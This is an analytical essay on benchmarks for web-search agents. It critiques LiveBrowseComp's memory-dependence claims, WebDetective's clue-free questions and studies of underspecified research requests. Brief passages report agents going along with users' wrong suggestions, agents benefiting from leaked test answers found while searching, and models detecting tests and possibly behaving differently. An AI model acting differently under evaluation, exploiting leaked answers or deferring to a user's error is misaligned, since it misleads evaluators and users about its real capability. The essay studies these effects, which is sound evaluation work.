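Masking a name forces an agent to search for it only if the model doesn't recognise the description. A model that connects the solar-powered fridge with Joey Hess can search for his name, which turns the masked question into an exact lookup. If it also remembers the Atari, it needs the search engine only to confirm the answer. In both cases, the score partly reflects what the model already knew.

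*LiveBrowseComp* takes this objection furthest, arguing that agents guess from memory and use search mainly to confirm their guesses, a habit it calls "intrinsic knowledge dependence". It reports three tests for this habit on existing questions, then introduces new questions about events too recent for the models to remember. The tests give strong evidence that memory raises scores, but are less convincing that agents search badly without it.

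### Answering without tools

For the first test, the team took away all search tools and gave each model four tries per question. MiniMax M2.5 did best on BrowseComp, answering 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once. The team also tested BrowseComp-ZH and two sets that are not purely about search, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. Across six models and all four question sets, the share of questions answered correctly at least once (closed-book pass@4) averaged 38.9%.

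MiniMax is an outlier on BrowseComp. The team's second test includes closed-book results for six models, and the other five scored between 19.7% and 25.5%. Pass@4 is also a generous measure, because it counts a question as correct if any of four tries succeeds. MiniMax's average for a single try could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it got each of those questions right only once, to 44.5%. The models were also prompted to make their "best educated guess", so some correct answers may have been lucky.

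Newer models can answer more questions from memory. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 80 BrowseComp questions, once each. It scored 52.5% without tools and 85.0% with a search engine. These questions are probably easier to answer from memory than most in BrowseComp, because the team kept only those whose evidence it could find in ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents compiled for training language models. OpenAI's training data very likely overlaps with ClimbMix.

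The same figures show that GPT-6.1 Sol can find things it doesn't know. It answered 42 questions without tools and 68 with them, so with tools it solved at least 26 of the 38 it had missed, or 68%. It might have remembered a few of those on another try without tools. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, answered 13 without tools and 22 with them, so it may have solved as few as 9 of the 67 it had missed.

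### Taking away the evidence

For its second test, *LiveBrowseComp* took BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed corpus whose makers labelled the documents that support each answer, and deleted those documents from the index, leaving the irrelevant and misleading ones. Agents could search as usual but could no longer find support for the right answer. Average pass@4 for the six models was 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% with the altered index. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 scored lowest with the altered index, at 2.3%.

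The team argues that a good agent would discount useless results and keep its original guess. It takes the fall as a sign that agents use search to confirm guesses and go wrong when confirmation doesn't come. That is possible, but an agent that relied mainly on its memory would have given the same answers as before, and these agents evidently changed their answers because of the search results.

They may have been right to do so. Suppose an agent's guess has an estimated 25% chance of being correct, and its searches find support for 80% of correct guesses and 5% of wrong ones. If the searches find nothing, the chance that the guess is correct falls to (0.25 × 0.2) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.95), or about 7%. The agent cannot tell that someone has removed the evidence. It could still offer the guess, since the test doesn't penalise wrong answers, but many users would rather it didn't.

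The instructions also differed, since the closed-book prompt urged models to commit to a candidate, while the default search prompt asked for a rigorous investigation and told them to "avoid unsupported speculation". A model that followed both would give fewer correct answers with search, even if its memory and judgement were the same. The published scores don't separate wrong answers from missing ones, so it isn't clear whether misleading documents fooled the agents or the agents declined to guess. The comparison would have been much cleaner if both conditions had used the same instructions and every agent had been asked for its best guess at the end.

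### Where the queries come from

For the third test, the team used agents' logs to trace where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, the information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. The share passed 60% later in the runs, and The Decoder, a news site, reads the team's chart as showing 70–80%.

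A query can come from the model's reasoning without containing a guess at the answer. An agent looking for the chess player from Riga might search for a list of Latvian grandmasters. That idea appears in neither the question nor the results, but it is a sensible inference and doesn't assume who the player is. The paper also doesn't explain how it counts queries that reuse words from the question. One would expect the rise over time if agents try new ideas after old ones fail.

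Deng and colleagues measured guessing more directly. In over a quarter of successful runs on OpenSeeker, the model named the answer before it appeared in any search result. This count excludes runs in which the model guessed an intermediate name, so memory probably helped in a larger share of runs.

*LiveBrowseComp* also reports that after agents retrieved supporting evidence, it appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 24.7–32.2% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the unused pages may have supported clues that the agent had already checked. Agents seem to make better use of pages that contain the answer, since the agents in Liu and Zhu's comparison were usually right once they had retrieved one.

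### Questions about recent events

To keep agents from answering from memory, the team wrote 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days. It started from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and filtered out famous events and facts that might soon change. One question asks for a film made by two production companies, one named after a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. The film is about diaspora and the search for home, and its director also plays the lead. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

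Three people tried each question, and the team dropped it if any of them solved it within half an hour. Reviewers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and rejected a question if they could replace all of them. This check shows that a question has at least one recent clue, but not that an agent needs that clue. For example, one question asks for software with a newly disclosed vulnerability. It also says that the product's name comes from a labour-related term and that its maker is a Canadian company with a bird in its name. A model that knew the company could probably answer WorkTime without knowing about the vulnerability.

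Such shortcuts must be rare, because every model scored below 2% without tools. The team then had a new group of people work on both sets of questions, using only web search and spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. The group solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those from BrowseComp.

The team concludes that the two sets are equally hard to search and that any drop in agents' scores must come from the loss of memory. This conclusion depends heavily on the human study, but the paper doesn't give the number of people or questions in it. If each group had 100 questions, a real difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed.

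### How far the scores fell

The team tested 11 models with search tools and averaged four tries per question.

| Model | BrowseComp | *LiveBrowseComp* | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
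| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

The paper reports a drop of 25–40 points, but the table shows drops of about 14 to 36, averaging 28.6. Agents also took longer on the new questions. On BrowseComp, they solved a cluster of questions in very few turns, as they would if they already suspected the answer. That cluster largely disappeared on the new set.

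Remembered answers cannot account for the whole drop. The six models in the evidence-removal test lost an average of 30.2 points, and their closed-book pass@4 averaged 26.1%. Even if they could recall all of those answers on every try and find none of them by searching, losing recall would lower their scores by only 26.1 points. The real effect must be a good deal smaller. Partial knowledge, such as recognising Hess without knowing about his computer, could explain some of the remaining drop.

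MiniMax M2.5 had nearly twice GLM 5.1's closed-book score but lost slightly less. If memory were the main cause of the losses, the models that knew most should have lost most. With six models this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the simplest version of the team's argument.

The team also argues that rankings on older benchmarks no longer predict performance. It reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new set, though the scores in the table give 0.77 for the new set. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models finish in the same order. With only eleven models, the difference between the two correlations doesn't mean much, and most of it comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which was last on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. Without that model, the correlation between BrowseComp and the new set is about 0.92.

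DeepSeek v3.2's good result also doesn't carry over to another set of recent questions. For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese, with answers based on facts from 2026. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 23.0% on the English questions and GLM-5 scored 39.2%, whereas DeepSeek was ahead by nine points on *LiveBrowseComp*. The two tests set different limits on tool calls, which may explain the reversal.

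Recent pages might simply be harder for agents to find, because search engines may not have indexed them yet and fewer other sites will have linked to them or repeated what they say. The choice of search service can matter a lot for this kind of material. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% with no search, 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The best and worst services differed by 34 points, nearly as much as the largest drop in the table, and the model scored lower with Tavily or DuckDuckGo than with no search.

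Search results can also be out of date. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that 20.2% of open models' answers to sports questions were stale when the models relied on search snippets alone, compared with one in 48 when they cited a page they had opened. Stale results should matter less for *LiveBrowseComp*, which avoids facts that change. The human results are also evidence against an explanation based on indexing, if the annotators used a search engine similar to the agents'. But the agents opened pages through an automated reader, which can fail on sites that a person can read easily.

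### When guessing first works

Even when agents do guess an answer and then confirm it, they aren't obviously doing anything wrong. A reference librarian who recognises a half-described novel will look up that title first. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* builds a search system around this idea. Its model sketches what a relevant document would probably contain and uses the sketch to write a query, but not as evidence for the answer. Averaged across ten retrieval benchmarks, the system beat both dense retrievers and agents that search in several rounds.

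The method depends on the agent giving up a guess when the evidence goes against it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with invented facts, so the agents could not answer from memory. Each question came with 19–29 short documents, some supporting the right answer and some a wrong one. One question was who wrote the fictional Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one version, the user says they believe, wrongly, that it was Maren Corvane and asks the agent to check.

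Wrong suggestions like this lowered accuracy by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6. The two GPT models' searches returned documents supporting the right answer much less often. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) also studies this bias in gathering evidence. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened such a document, but even then GLM-5 went along with the user in a quarter of cases and MiniMax M2.5 in nearly half.

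A model may give a user's suggestion more weight than its own guess. When Xiao and Yu asked the agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent than those of user suggestions. Correct user suggestions generally improved accuracy. Guessing first therefore seems useful for a model that guesses well, but risky if the model rarely revises its guesses. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis doesn't reliably help, since it raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5.

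### Memory on exact lookups

Models can answer many plainly worded questions from memory too. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that models often skip searching on standard sets such as Natural Questions and TriviaQA for this reason. Plain and vague questions differ in how much worse an agent does when it can't answer from memory.

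Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested three models on both HotpotQA and BrowseComp. HotpotQA's multi-hop questions are much closer to exact lookups than BrowseComp's because they give the agent a name to start from.

| Model | HotpotQA, no tools | HotpotQA, search | BrowseComp, no tools | BrowseComp, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.7% | 94.6% | 52.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.8% | 65.7% | 16.3% | 27.5% |
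| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.5% | 70.1% | 5.0% | 16.3% |

Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol leads Qwen, a far smaller model, by 62.2 points on HotpotQA. When both models can use a search engine, the lead shrinks to 24.5 points, because Qwen can look up much of the information it lacks. On BrowseComp, search widens the lead from 47.5 points to 68.7. Qwen's searches found support for 83.9% of the facts needed on HotpotQA, close to GPT-6.1 Sol's 90.2%. On BrowseComp, Qwen's searches found support for 31.4% of them, compared with 75.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

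*NanoKnow* (2026) found something similar for plain questions with a more controlled method, which gave small models of different sizes a passage containing the answer. On one question set, this multiplied the smallest model's accuracy by 4.4 and the largest model's by 2.6.

Search makes up for a lack of knowledge much better when the question supplies a name. On a masked question, an agent that recognises nothing in the description has to search with the clues alone, and a weak agent often gets nowhere. GPT-6.1 Sol is also better at reasoning and at choosing queries, so its larger lead on BrowseComp doesn't come from memory alone. Knowledge still matters on masked questions. The agent needs less of it to answer one than to recall the final fact, but any knowledge it has can save it a great deal of searching.

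### Keeping memory out of the score

The most popular way to keep models from answering from memory is to write new questions about recent events. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) argues that with a fixed set of questions, nobody can tell whether a model found the answer or remembered it. The benchmark therefore generates its questions from recent news articles and updates them regularly.

A model can sometimes guess the answer to a question about events after its training. DeepSeek v3.2 dates from 2025, so it cannot have learned the 2026 facts in Wang and colleagues' question set during training. Without tools, it still answered 6.3% of the English questions and 10.3% of the Chinese ones correctly. It had also written the questions, which may have made its guesses unusually good.

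This remedy is also temporary, because the training data of a model trained in late 2026 may well cover the films and software flaws in *LiveBrowseComp*. Wang and colleagues plan to update their questions every year and remove those that most leading models can answer without tools. A yearly update is cheap compared with paying people to write questions, but the first version still took about 40,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The updates also mean that scores from different years come from different questions.

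Other researchers have tried to limit the effect of what the model already knows. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) compares ways to divide a search between models, with a separate model writing the final answer. DeepSeek could answer 36.65% of the 3,869 test questions without searching, so the researchers had Qwen3-32B write the final answers instead, because it could answer only 18.58% that way. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) keeps only problems that a model fails from memory but solves when given the right documents. This works for the models used in the filtering, but a later model may know more.

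An easier option is to run each agent with and without tools and publish both results for every question. Readers could then see how often an agent succeeded with tools on questions it had failed from memory. This would not detect partial knowledge, but it would work on both old and new benchmarks.

Besides memory, leaked test questions and answers can distort a score. Agents sometimes come across them while searching, and *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* reports that this inflated scores by up to 4%. Models can also often detect tests, as Fortune (2025) reported of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and may behave differently as a result.

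## Whether a list of clues gives the answer away

Besides the worry that agents can answer masked questions from memory, another criticism is that these questions contain too many clues. Each clue gives the agent something to search for and to check a candidate answer against. A short question that names its subject gives the agent much less to go on, so it could have to discover more to answer the question.

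*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and introduces WebDetective, a benchmark whose questions contain no such help. The paper is right that an exactly worded question can be hard to answer, but its results don't show that clues make a search easy.

### Two kinds of hint

Song and colleagues divide the hints in questions into two kinds. Path-hinting spells out the chain of reasoning, as in older multi-hop question sets such as HotpotQA. Specification-hinting lists attributes that together fit only the answer, as in BrowseComp. Their main example is about the family of Kane Cornes, an Australian football commentator and former player.

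| Type of question | Wording |
|---|---|
| Path-hinting | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? |
| Specification-hinting | Which former footballer and presenter on the radio station 5AA is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? |
| No hint | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? |

The answer to all three questions is Graham Cornes. For the first, the agent looks up Kane's brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother Nicole, then Nicole's husband. For the second, it has to find a man who fits the whole description. For the third, it is supposed to work out for itself that it can find the father by looking up the brother.

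The third question is the easiest on the ordinary web, where an exact lookup of Kane's Wikipedia page gives his father's name. It takes three steps only because Song and colleagues hide the direct route.

The three steps also don't prove the answer. Chad could be a half-brother who shares only Kane's mother, in which case the husband of Chad's stepmother might not be related to Kane. Nicole could also have separated from the father and married someone else. Neither is true in this family, and Graham is a very good guess, but an agent with only these three facts cannot be certain. The path-hinting question asks only for the husband, so the same facts do prove its answer. Removing the hint therefore makes the evidence less conclusive as well as harder to find.

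### A Wikipedia with hidden links

Song and colleagues build each question from a simple one that a Wikipedia page answers directly. They remove the link between that page and the answer, and their software finds the shortest remaining chain of links between the two. The sentence containing each link becomes a piece of evidence.

The agent then works in a controlled copy of Wikipedia, where each name on the chain stays hidden until the agent opens the page before it. Nicole's name appears only after the agent opens Chad's page, and Graham's only after it opens Nicole's. This prevents the agent from finding the answer on an unrelated page that mentions both Kane and Graham.

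Agents can evidently still reach some answers by other routes. One question asks which compilation album includes the song "Loneliness of a Middle Distance Runner". The intended chain goes from the novel that inspired the title to a single, and from the single to the album. Song and colleagues note that an agent could instead go from the novel to the band, Belle and Sebastian, and find the album in the band's discography, and they accept answers found this way.

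Most chains of links have nothing to do with the question, so a language model, Qwen3-235B, tests whether every step is needed. A question passes only if the model fails to answer it from memory, succeeds with all the evidence, and fails again when any one piece is missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 of the questions that had passed and kept only 200. *Demystifying Deep Search* lists irrelevant evidence and gaps in the logic as common reasons for rejection. The automatic tests evidently let a lot of bad questions through. Their results also depend on what Qwen can answer without evidence, so a step that Qwen needs may be unnecessary for a model that can answer more from memory.

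### How 25 models did

The finished questions need 2.85 steps on average, and 86% need two or three. Song and colleagues tested 25 models, allowing 40 tool calls per question and a context window of about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The best model, OpenAI's o3-Pro, answered 56.0% of the questions correctly.

These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. Song and colleagues' best result was still 56.0% when they presented the work at a conference in 2026.

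Song and colleagues score search, use of evidence and refusal separately. The search score is mainly the share of questions for which the agent had all the information it needed. An agent meets this standard if it opened every page on the chain, or if another model can answer the question from the pages it opened. The agent can also fill gaps from memory, which they test by asking it to complete statements such as "Kane Cornes has brother...". The search score also includes some questions that the agent answered correctly after a short search without meeting the standard. The score therefore measures what the model already knows as well as what it finds.

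The other two scores each combine two shares, P and R, as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For use of evidence, R is the share of questions with sufficient information that the agent answered correctly, and P is the share of its attempted answers that were both correct and supported by sufficient information. For refusal, R is the share of questions with insufficient information that the agent declined to answer, and P is the share of its refusals that were made on such questions.

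| Model | Correct | Search score | Use of evidence (F1) | Refusal (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 78.0% | 49.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 80.0% | 49.6% | 8.9% |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 77.5% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5% | 76.5% | 48.5% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.5% | 72.0% | 24.2% | 6.6% |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 13.5% | 57.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest search score but answered only about half of the 200 questions correctly. It had the information for 158 questions and answered 88 of those correctly, or 56%. It lacked the information for the other 42, but it refused to answer only two of them and got 13 right.

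### Weak search or weak use of evidence

Song and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is combining evidence rather than finding it. They note that GPT-5 had sufficient information for 79% of questions but a "generation score" of only 23%. But this score is a poor measure of how well an agent combines evidence, because it also penalises failed searches. It averages the two F1 scores and multiplies the result by the share of questions with sufficient information. An agent that had GPT-5's information and always used it perfectly, but never refused a question, would score only 35%.

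The 56% is better evidence, although some of those failures may be failures of discovery. A model may know that Kane has a brother without realising that the brother could lead to the father, and WebDetective is supposed to test whether it realises this. The memory test removes the need for that realisation by asking about the brother. If the model completes the sentence, Song and colleagues count it as having had that evidence all along.

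They also gave each model only the relevant evidence it had found, leaving out the rest of its search. Where GPT-5 had failed despite having enough information, this fixed nearly twice as many failures as it left unfixed. (The published rates don't add up as their definitions require, so only the ratio is usable.) The ratio suggests that GPT-5 often found what it needed and then lost track of it. Across all 25 models, however, more of these failures remained than were fixed.

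Newer results suggest that the bottleneck varies from model to model. In *AgentHop*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The agent gets the identifier of one paper and has to follow citations to the one or two others that contain the answer. A search counts as successful only if the agent read part of every paper it needed, so recalling a paper from memory doesn't count.

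On questions that needed two papers, Gemini 3 Pro read both 75% of the time and answered 97% of those questions correctly, so search was its weaker skill. Kimi-K2.5 read both papers 57% of the time and answered only half of those questions correctly. The four answer options probably help an agent decide what to look for, so AgentHop may understate how hard it is to combine evidence. Even so, the two models appear to need different improvements.

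In some tasks, evidence may also be harder to use than to reach. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, gave eight agents tasks such as moderating a forum, where the decisive evidence was not immediately visible. The agents often reached the relevant pages but rarely extracted that evidence from them.

### Refusing to answer

GPT-5 and Grok-4 each answered 101 of WebDetective's questions correctly. Of the rest, GPT-5 refused three and got 96 wrong, while Grok-4 refused 49 and got 50 wrong. As with SimpleQA, the share of correct answers alone doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of none.

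The refusal scores are harder to interpret, because they depend on a judgement of whether the agent had enough information, and that judgement seems unreliable. o3-Pro was judged to lack the information for 58 questions but still got 29 of them right. That is 50%, compared with 58% on the questions for which it was judged to have everything it needed. It may have guessed well, or it may have known things that the memory test missed. Either way, if it had refused all 58, it would have lost those 29 correct answers.

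Questions with no answer avoid this problem. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, built 889 of them, each with a false premise, an unknowable fact or a missing detail in a chain of otherwise sound steps. The best of ten newer models, Qwen3.5-397B, declined or challenged the question for the right reason 42.9% of the time. Access to search lowered this rate for the other nine models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, fell from 31.6% to 17.0%. Xie and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and didn't tell them they could refuse, so they might do better in other settings.

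An agent may also get no clear signal that the evidence is missing, because search engines nearly always return something. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the passages containing the answers and had the search tool refuse when it had nothing relevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models usually abstained when the tool refused. The more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead.

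### Whether clues give the agent a place to start

Song and colleagues are right that a list of clues helps an agent recognise the answer, but the agent first has to think of Graham Cornes or find his name. Their example makes this easy by naming 5AA, which narrows the search to a few presenters. If the question mentioned only "a commercial radio station", the agent would have much less to search with.

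*Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a "cold start" problem. An agent that reads a long question tends to put several clues into its first query. If the results support only some of them, the agent may spend many steps following the wrong lead.

One remedy is to prepare the first set of results before the agent begins. A language model splits the question into clues, 9.6 on average, and the software searches for each one separately. Another model then ranks the combined results, about 2,500 documents, by how well each fits the whole question, and the agent receives the top five. This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 83.1% to 90.5% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 68.1% to 79.0%. Some of the gain probably comes from the ranking model rather than from separating the clues.

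On 200 multi-hop questions that usually name the events or sources involved, the same method gained only a point or less. This fits the idea that agents have more trouble getting started when a question gives them a description. But the results also partly support Song and colleagues, because each clue could be used as a separate search. Of the 79 questions that GPT-5.5 still got wrong, only three failed because the searches never returned a document containing the answer. In 44 cases, such a document was in the results but the agent never looked at it. However, clues may be much less reliable on the live web than in this small collection.

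A direct test would give the same agents all three versions of each question, using the same collection. Song and colleagues tested only the version without hints, so their results don't show how much the hints would have helped. Comparing their scores with those on BrowseComp is also inconclusive. DeepSeek-R1 did better on WebDetective (20.0%) than it had on BrowseComp in the test by Li and colleagues, while o4-mini did worse (21.0%). The tools and collections differed, but these scores give no sign that questions without clues are generally harder.

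Song and colleagues also say that real users rarely provide this much help. That is probably true of everyday searches, but people describing half-remembered films on I Remember This Movie wrote about eight sentences each.

### Exactly worded questions that are hard to search for

WebDetective hides links, so its agents search a web unlike the real one. *Demystifying Deep Search* describes agents that learned of Chad, chose not to open his page and concluded that the answer was unavailable, which it treats as giving up too early. On the real web, though, an agent that had searched several times for a famous footballer's father and found nothing would have good reason to stop, because a page naming him would normally have come up by then.

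Other sources more often lack links of this kind. A local archive might record a man's brother and the brother's stepmother without stating who the man's father was. Song and colleagues suggest building similar tests from news archives and company records, and their results are probably a better guide to searching such sources than to ordinary browsing.

An even plainer request can be hard if the agent has poor tools. In the game WikiRace, players try to get from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) gave models the exact titles of both pages, up to 50 links to choose from at each step, and a limit of 30 steps. Gemini 3.1, the best of the models, finished 96.0% of games when the pages were three or four links apart but only 29.0% when they were seven or eight apart. Models often chose a sensible route at first, then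 went in loops when it failed. People also find the game hard. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026) found that the best of its somewhat older models did about as well as human players.

These requests are exact, and a player with a search box could open the target page by typing its title. They are difficult because the player has to get there by links. The ease of a search depends not only on the request's wording but also on the collection, the tools and what the agent already knows. An exact request can therefore be hard to search for, and one that leaves out the name can be easy, like the one that quoted the Canadian union leader.

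## Requests that leave out what only the user knows

An underspecified request lacks information that only the user can supply, whereas the information missing from a masked question is somewhere the agent can look, however hard the question is. If someone asks for a good laptop for university without giving a budget, an agent could read every laptop review on the web and still not know what they can afford.

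Asking the user is pointless in the first case and often the best option in the second. Most browsing tests don't let agents ask. In the few that do, agents from 2025 and early 2026 seem to have asked too rarely and often answered a different question from the one the user had in mind.

### Where the missing information is

Whether a request is masked or underspecified depends on what the agent can search. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes software that generates practice tasks for agents and the simulated workplace records needed to solve them. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how much each request leaves out. At 0.2, one employee asks about attrition in "the Fall 2025 ADN cohort" before a follow-up by ACEN, which accredits nursing courses. At 0.6, the request mentions only attrition and "the accreditation response". At 0.9, it is "Are we ready for the ACEN follow-up?"

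An agent with only the open web couldn't answer the last version, because it wouldn't know which college was asking. An agent with access to the college's records could find out that the issue is attrition, look up the 15% limit in the accreditation policy, and divide the number of students who withdrew by the number who enrolled. For this second agent, the request is masked rather than underspecified. The software lists every detail it removes from a request and checks that the agent can still find each one in the records.

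It is still a borderline case, because the employee might have used "ready" to mean something else, such as having the paperwork finished. An agent can learn from the records what the accreditor wants, but not which part the employee is worried about. Noronha and colleagues check that no other answer is equally defensible. This check makes automatic marking possible, but it also excludes the requests an agent most needs to ask about.

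A vaguer request isn't always harder to search for. Unlike the 0.6 version, the 0.9 version names ACEN, and searching the college's files for that name might lead straight to the right folder. When the team raised the vagueness setting, made the tasks more complex and added more misleading records, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 mostly failed rose from 10% to 39%. It isn't clear how much of that increase came from vagueness.

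### What three researchers left out

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) study what happens when people give incomplete requests to research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They call their method UNDERSPEC-DR. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used the agent DR Tulu for two weeks on questions from their own work. If a report wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote and resubmitted the request until they were satisfied.

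This produced 203 pairs of first and final requests. In 176 pairs, the final request included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first requests, 45% left out scope, such as a period, place or population; 37% left out a precise technical term; and 33% left out preferences, such as criteria for a comparison. About a fifth left out more than one of these.

Three people are too few to show what researchers in general leave out. The sample also contains only questions that DR Tulu failed to answer satisfactorily at first, so it doesn't show how common underspecified requests are. Some of the added details, such as technical terms, may have come from the first report, in which case the researchers didn't know them when they first asked.

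The team then took complete questions from three existing benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 mini remove the scope, the terminology, the preferences or all three. Two authors checked the rewrites and corrected some. To test whether such rewrites looked natural, the team also made similar rewrites of the researchers' final requests and asked GPT-4o to tell them apart from the real first requests. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, only slightly better than guessing.

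### Good citations for the wrong question

DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 answered both the complete and the incomplete questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded every report against the complete question, mostly using a list of points that a good answer should cover. The table shows the average scores for the complete questions and for the versions with all three kinds of detail removed.

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
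|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1% → 29.4% | 47.7% → 30.8% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0% → 21.5% | 52.4% → 37.7% | 39.1% → 21.4% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0% → 33.4% | 43.8% → 20.7% | 43.1% → 25.9% |

Most real first requests lacked only one kind of detail, so these drops in score are probably larger than a typical user would see. But removing only the scope still lowered the score significantly in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, and removing only the terminology also did so in seven. Removing only the preferences did so in four, though fewer questions stated preferences, so a difference was harder to detect.

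One question was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83% to 42%. The second report may have been a good answer to the question the agent received, but it scored low because it didn't match an intention the agent couldn't have known.

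Obscuring a term sometimes made a question closer to a masked one. When the rewrite replaced the name of a particular species with "a fungus", DR Tulu's score fell from 75% to 25%. The literature describes several fungi that fit the question, and only the user knew which one they meant. In a question about purifying biogas, however, the rewrite changed "sodium hydroxide" to "a base" and "zeolite" to "a mineral adsorbent", and DR Tulu's report still covered both materials. Its score rose from 59% to 84%.

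Wen and colleagues also measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are cited for. When all the details were removed from the requests, precision went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was significant. They conclude that incomplete requests don't cause more hallucination. This applies only to claims with citations, and about half of DR Tulu's citations didn't support their claims even when the requests were complete. Because precision barely changed, checking the citations may not show a user that the report answers the wrong question.

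They also suggest that agents trained specifically for research are more sensitive to missing details, because the higher-scoring agents generally lost more points. But those agents had more points to lose, and on ResearchQA all three lost 60% to 65% of their original score. On ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 started with the highest score and lost the least.

### How the agents filled the gaps

With all the details removed, the agents searched more widely. They moved between different aspects of a topic more often, narrowed their queries less often and retrieved more new documents. Their queries also contained fewer words from the user's request and more words that had not yet appeared in the request, earlier queries or retrieved documents.

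The team takes this as a sign that agents fill the gaps with what they learned in training. Part of the change is automatic, since a shorter request has fewer words to reuse. But DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch also took a smaller share of their new query words from the documents they had found, which is harder to explain by the shorter request.

The agents rarely asked what the user meant. Even when all the details were missing, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked a clarifying question in at most 2% of runs on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4 did so in 13–18%. In most of the other runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

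Sometimes an agent noticed that the request left something out, stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four kinds of rewrite, the resulting reports lost more points than those in which the agent didn't notice the gap, perhaps because agents notice only the worst gaps. A stated assumption could still help readers, because if it is wrong, they can see that immediately and stop reading.

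Nobody replied to the agents' clarifying questions, so asking them could not improve a score. Asking probably lowered some scores, but it can't explain much of the fall from the scores on complete questions. Even if GPT-5.4 scored zero on ResearchQA every time it asked a clarifying question, its other answers would have averaged about 26%, far below the 61% it scored on complete questions.

### Tests that let the agent ask

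In *InteractComp*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 210 questions, each describing a little-known thing using only features it shares with a more famous one. The agent can search the web or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user, a language model given the details that distinguish the right answer. The researchers tested GPT-5 under five conditions.

| What GPT-5 could use | Correct answers |
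|---|---|
| Memory only | 7.6% |
| Search | 9.5% |
| Questions to the user | 25.2% |
| Search and questions to the user | 13.7% |
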